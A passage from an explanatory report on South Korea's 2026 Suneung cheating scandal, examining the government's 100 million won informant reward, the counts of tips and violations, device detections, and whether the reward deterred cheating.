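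### Bounty hunters and weak tips

The conservative daily Segye Ilbo published a column by Joo Choon-ryul on 18 November under the headline "100 million won Suneung paparazzi". Joo wrote that South Korea is overflowing with schemes that reward people for reporting wrongdoing. Koreans have nicknames formed like "hakparazzi" for people who report illegal rubbish dumping, bad food and tax evasion. Joo cited research that counted 120 reward schemes introduced by central government agencies up to 2020.

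Some people soon joked about catching cheats for the reward. On 26 November one of them wrote on social media that they would take a day off work for the next Suneung, in November 2027, because catching a cheat would pay better than most investments.

This particular plan wouldn't work, because the public can't enter the exam rooms. A hunter would have to register as a candidate, which has cost less than 50,000 won in recent years. In the invented example above, a hunter who ignored the questions and watched the others all day might catch half of the cheats whom proctors miss, instead of one in ten. The average gain would then be 1.2 million won, more than ten times a day's pay at the minimum wage. If only one candidate in 10,000 cheats with a device, the average gain falls to 120,000 won. Almost every hunter would earn nothing, and proctors would soon notice a candidate who only stared at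 the others. Still, the reward is more tempting to someone who doesn't care about the exam than to the candidates whose parents were complaining.

Weak tips are a more realistic problem than professional hunters. Reporting a vague suspicion with a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning the reward is worth 100,000 won on average, or nearly ten hours' pay at the minimum wage. The same tip would be worth only 2,000 won under the cram-school scheme, where the top payment was about 2 million won. A very large reward can therefore make even almost certainly useless tips worth sending, and officials have to read them all.

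The Commission requires informants to sign their reports and attach evidence, which should discourage some of this because it takes more effort than repeating a rumour. The government could also reject reports that contain nothing to investigate. But stricter rules might deter a cheater's friend who has good evidence but is nervous about reporting it, so the Commission probably has to accept some useless tips to get useful ones. By 27 November, 채 was already asking whether the reward explained the number of tips officials had received.

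### Support at home and coverage abroad

Most of the public arguments for the reward came from the government. In a post on 17 November, Lee compared high-tech cheating to theft because it takes grades from candidates who have worked hard, and he promised to fight it with wartime determination. Four days later, he ended another post by calling a fair world "the Korea we dream of", according to 김민지.

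Tougher action in general had some public support. 채's earlier article reported that many people online welcomed Prime Minister Han's measures. Those measures included metal detectors but not the reward, so people who welcomed them did not necessarily want the state to pay informants.

Foreign coverage focused on the size of the reward. Stasiuk, writing with Bloomberg for the Polish business daily Puls Biznesu on 18 November, called the rewards gigantic and presented them as part of a crackdown in an already strict education system. The article described the cheating cases behind the decision but not the objections from Korean parents and candidates.

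The Polish coverage correctly reported that Lee had offered at least 100 million won, while Insight told Korean readers that morning that the reward was at most 100 million. Insight's article appeared about 11 hours before 김다운 reported the ceiling announced by the Prime Minister's Office, so some journalists had misread Lee's post before the ministries adopted the lower offer.

### What the government changed

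The government corrected this confusion about the amount but made no clear concession to the critics. According to 김다운, the Commission's final terms raised the maximum reward and kept the payments to cheats who report their accomplices, even though people on Orbi had already pointed out that friends could stage a case.

The larger sum drew more ridicule. By 26 November, 이데일리 was reporting growing criticism online, with a headline in which someone considered taking the Suneung next year too.

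On exam day, the Commission said it would pay a reward only after officials had taken formal action against the cheat. This was the closest thing to a concession, and it reassured people who feared that the state would pay for unproven accusations. But no official presented the condition as an answer to the critics, and the Commission normally waits for the result of an investigation before paying a reward. It has not announced any special rules against bounty hunters or informants who accuse candidates in public.

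## What tips and detections followed the exam

By 25 November, six days after the exam, the Education Ministry's cheating report centre had received 306 tips, but only about a quarter were directly about suspected cheating. The ministry gave the figures to Kim Hee-jung, an opposition lawmaker, whose office released them two days later, 채 reported.

| Subject of the tip | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
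| Online posts | 128 | 41.8% |
| Suspected cheating | 78 | 25.5% |
| Suggestions, worries and general questions | 44 | 14.4% |
| Proctors or the running of the exam | 29 | 9.5% |
| Other | 27 | 8.8% |

### What the tips were about

The largest group of tips concerned posts in which someone hinted at cheating, traded equipment or explained how to cheat. Such a tip can help the police find a seller, but is unlikely to earn a reward alone. Several people may also have reported the same post. On 23 November the police were looking into just 19 posts, including 12 confessions, four offers of equipment and two announcements of planned cheating, according to *경찰, 수능 부정행위 111건 중 4건 수사 착수…자백글 12건도 조사 중* (박, 2026). However, the police and the ministry counted separately, and the police may have seen no reason to follow up many of the posts that people reported to the ministry.

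The 78 tips about suspected cheating are closest to what Lee wanted. It is unclear how many named a candidate or came with evidence, and some may concern earlier exams. If officials confirmed one in ten, which is only a guess, and each confirmed tip exposed one cheater, the Commission would owe about 800 million won.

Tips about the 2025 exam may be hard to check. Chung Sung-kook, an opposition lawmaker, said 73 schools had destroyed test papers from that exam before the one-year retention period ended (곽, 2026, *올해 수능 부정행위 70% 급증, 스마트기기 적발 3.6배*).

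The ministry planned to sort the tips by type, check the facts where necessary and publish updates. *수능 성적 발표일(12월 11일) 미뤄질 가능성?”…교육부 답변* (김, 2026) reported that it would not delay the exam results, due on 11 December, because university admissions depend on them. If an informant exposes a cheat in late December, the cheat may therefore already have used the score to apply to a university.

The true number of tips is higher than 306, because that figure covers only the ministry's centre. The Commission was also taking tips, but it does not appear to have published a count by 28 November. *포상금 1억원 내걸자... 수능 부정행위 신고 일주일 만에 306건* (채 and 김, 2026) does not give the number of tips for 2025, so it is hard to tell whether 306 is unusual.

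### Violations of every kind

Officials recorded 474 violations at the 2026 exam, about 70 per cent more than the 279 recorded a year earlier. The changes by type come from 박 (2026), *수능 스마트기기 부정행위 112건 적발...지난해보다 3.6배 늘어*, and subtracting them from the 2026 figures gives the figures for 2025.

| Violation | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart devices | 31 | 112 | +81 |
| Breaking the fourth-period answer rules | 74 | 127 | +53 |
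| Other, such as disobeying a proctor | 19 | 57 | +38 |
| Writing answers after the time was up | 102 | 127 | +25 |
| Simple electronic devices | 53 | 51 | −2 |
| **Total** | **279** | **474** | **+195** |

About three-quarters of the violations in 2026 did not involve a smart device. In the fourth period, candidates take several subjects one after another and may work on only one at a time, so a candidate can break the rules by turning to the wrong paper. Candidates also break the rules by writing after the bell, which was the most common violation of the previous five years. Failing to hand in banned items came second, with 348 cases, or 28.3 per cent of the total, according to 김희은. That implies about 1,230 violations in five years, or roughly 250 a year, so the 2026 total was nearly double the average.

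### From 98 device cases to 112

The ministry announced 98 device cases on the evening of the exam, 111 the next day and 112 the following week. The first figure, reported in *교육부 "수능 부정행위자 98명…시험중 스마트기기 활용 5건* (김, 2026), covered only the time up to the end of the fourth period at 4:37 p.m.

| How officials found the device | Announced 19 November | Announced 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| First emergency alert, 8:30 a.m. | 31 | 31 |
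| Second alert, 2:21 p.m. | 11 | 11 |
| Third alert, 2:57 p.m. | 7 | 12 |
| Other checks, such as Wi-Fi signal detection | 44 | 52 |
| Candidate caught using it | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **98** | **111** |

The ministry explained that test sites had sent in more reports and confirmations, including some from the fifth period, 손 reported. The fifth period can't account for all 13 extra cases, because five came from the third alert, which went out well before that period began. Test sites must have reported or confirmed those five late.

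Follow-up checks had raised the number of device cases from 98 on exam day to 112 by 25 November, according to *올해 수능 부정행위 지난해보다 70% 증가했다* (서, 2026). The article's headline describes a rise from 98 to a final 474, but the 474 includes violations of every kind.

Of the first 111 cases found through alerts and other checks, 38 were in Seoul and 20 were in the surrounding Gyeonggi Province, which usually has more candidates. Candidates in Seoul may have hidden more phones, or staff there may have searched harder.

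### The six serious cases

The ministry filed criminal complaints against six candidates on 23 November, though 이대희 reported that it was still citing five that afternoon. The earlier list had two people who used phones in the toilet, while the list the ministry gave parliament on 27 November had three. The third may be the 112th device case, or one the ministry had already counted and later judged more serious.

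According to 곽, the six consisted of:

- three candidates who photographed questions with a phone in the toilet
- one who used a phone in the exam room
- one who photographed questions with a small camera
- one whom proctors caught with smart glasses

It is not clear that any of the candidates used AI. 김동현 of iNews24 wrote on 23 November that nobody had confirmed AI use by the five candidates known at that point. A candidate can send a photograph to a friend instead of an AI model, and may be caught before getting an answer from either.

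The candidate with the camera was the 20-year-old who told police he had been anxious. 안준영 reported that a proctor became suspicious during the mathematics paper because the candidate stayed hunched over. He had a camera slightly smaller than a palm and ordinary Bluetooth earphones, and he had left a tablet in his bag in the corridor. All the devices were switched on. He said he had bought the equipment only a few days before the exam, when the tax accountant's confession was probably already in the news. He took it into the exam despite the warnings that week, whether or not he had heard about the reward.

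By 23 November, police were investigating four candidates for obstructing official duties by deception and had questioned two of them. The four were the candidate with the camera, the one with smart glasses, and two people in Seoul who had hidden phones, one in a shoe and the other in clothing. All four investigations followed calls from the exam sites to the police emergency number, according to *경찰, 수능 스마트기기 부정행위 4건 본격 수사* (안, 2026).

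### Whether the reward caused the increase

When 채 asked whether the reward had worked, the article cited both the 306 tips and the rise in violations. The reward may well have brought in tips, but there is no good evidence that it led officials to find more violations.

The 100 million won reward may have prompted some of the 306 messages, since it was in the news for days and a short tip takes little effort to send. But the tax accountant's confession and the suspicions about other exams would have led some people to write to the ministry anyway. The centre also accepted tips about every earlier Suneung, which gave people more to report. Of the 306 messages, 73 were suggestions, questions or complaints about how the exam was run, which could not earn a reward.

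Daily figures would be more useful than the total. If tips about suspected cheating jumped after the Commission's new terms became public on the evening of 23 November, the reward would be a likely reason. But the ministry's count ends only two days later, and the announcement also reminded people that they could report cheating.

The ministry attributed all of the first 111 device cases to alerts, other checks or catching a candidate in the act, and listed none as the result of a tip. It might have counted a search as an ordinary check even if another candidate had tipped off the proctor, but nothing in its account suggests that this happened often.

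The alerts, new in 2026, exposed 54 phones, equal to two-thirds of the increase of 81 in device cases. If no other check had found those phones, there would have been 58 device cases without the alerts, still nearly twice as many as in 2025. The government also sent thousands of extra staff to look for devices, which could easily account for the rest of the increase.

The rise in other violations is harder to explain, since the extra staff were not mainly there to catch candidates writing after the bell. Proctors may have recorded small offences more strictly because they were under national scrutiny. Candidates also had many more instructions to follow, about glasses, buttons and bags, which might be why the "other" category tripled. Both explanations are guesses, but they are more plausible than the reward, because an informant would have struggled to prove afterwards that someone had kept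 writing for ten seconds too long.

Cases involving simple electronic devices fell from 53 to 51, which doesn't fit the idea that stricter searches raised cases in every category. The warnings may have persuaded some candidates to leave these devices at home, although a change of two could also be chance.

### Why the totals cannot measure deterrence

If the reward deterred some people from cheating, it lowered the number of cases detected. Stricter searches raised that number by catching a larger share of the remaining cheaters. The total alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

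For example, the numbers of candidates with hidden devices in this table are invented, but each row ends with the number of cases officials actually found.

| Scenario | Candidates with a hidden device | Share found | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 310 | 10% | 31 |
| 2026, if attempts halved | 155 | 72% | 112 |
| 2026, if attempts doubled | 620 | 18% | 112 |

Cases rise 3.6-fold in both the second and third rows, but the government's measures were very successful in the second and failed to stop a sharp rise in hidden devices in the third. Even in the second row, the reward would be only part of the reason for the success, along with the searches, the alerts and the threat of a ten-year ban.

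Serious cases, which are closer to what the reward was meant to prevent, rose only from five to six. Given how much more searching there was, this could be a faint sign that fewer people tried to cheat. But the numbers are tiny, and they leave out the cheats proctors don't notice, who worry the government most. The ministry also decided that merely wearing smart glasses during the 2026 exam would count as using them, which makes the comparison with 2025 less exact.

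Universities also held essay exams after the Suneung. Proctors had caught people with smart glasses at such exams in October, but the ministry told parliament that 14 universities had found no cheating with smart devices in their own tests up to 25 November. The universities were searching for radio signals by then, and found some candidates who just had wireless earphones in a pocket. Would-be cheats may have been scared off, but this is weak evidence that the reward deterred them, because it was for reporting cheating in the Suneung and fear of the new searches would have had the same effect.

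Next year's figures will be no easier to compare. The ministry wants to use metal detectors at the entrances to test sites and develop radio detectors for exam rooms, and it estimates that education offices need about 40 billion won (about $30 million) more for equipment. If candidates have to give up their phones at the gate, device cases could fall sharply in 2027 even if the reward deters nobody.

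The ministry could learn more by recording whether a tip came before the first suspicion in each case. It could then count the cheats it would otherwise have missed, although this wouldn't show how many people the reward deterred from cheating.

### Cases opened and rewards paid

As of 28 November, there were no public reports of a reward being paid or of a tip under the scheme leading to a criminal case. The four police investigations and six criminal complaints all concerned people whom officials had caught at the exam.

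Tips may have contributed to other inquiries. A police task force that began work on 16 November had found 33 suspected cases of cheating by 23 November, five of them involving equipment such as smart glasses or tiny earpieces. The police did not say what led to these suspicions, and the task force also covers exams other than the Suneung.

There was also no news of a cheat using Lee's offer to confess and report others. The 12 online confessions are not evidence that the offer worked. Police were already checking seven such posts on the afternoon of 17 November, hours before Lee announced the reward, according to 안승진. Hong Seok-ki, the head of the National Office of Investigation, said on 23 November that police still had to establish whether the 12 were genuine.

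The number of false tips among the 306 is also unknown. The ministry sorted the tips by subject, not by whether they were true, and had not yet published the results of any checks.

The lack of payments by late November means little, because the Commission had been taking reports for only eight days and cannot pay until a case is resolved. On 27 November the acting education minister, Choi Eun-ok, was still promising parliament that informants would receive at least 100 million won once officials confirmed the cheating.

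Officials want to settle the penalties for candidates caught at the exam, including any appeals, before the results come out on 11 December. Those decisions are unlikely to lead to rewards, because proctors and phone alerts, not informants, exposed the cheating. The government also plans to recheck the answers of candidates who are due to enter university (정, 2026, *수능 스마트기기 부정행위 112건…대학 합격 예정자 답안도 전수 재검토*). If that check finds a cheat before an informant does, there will be no informant to reward.
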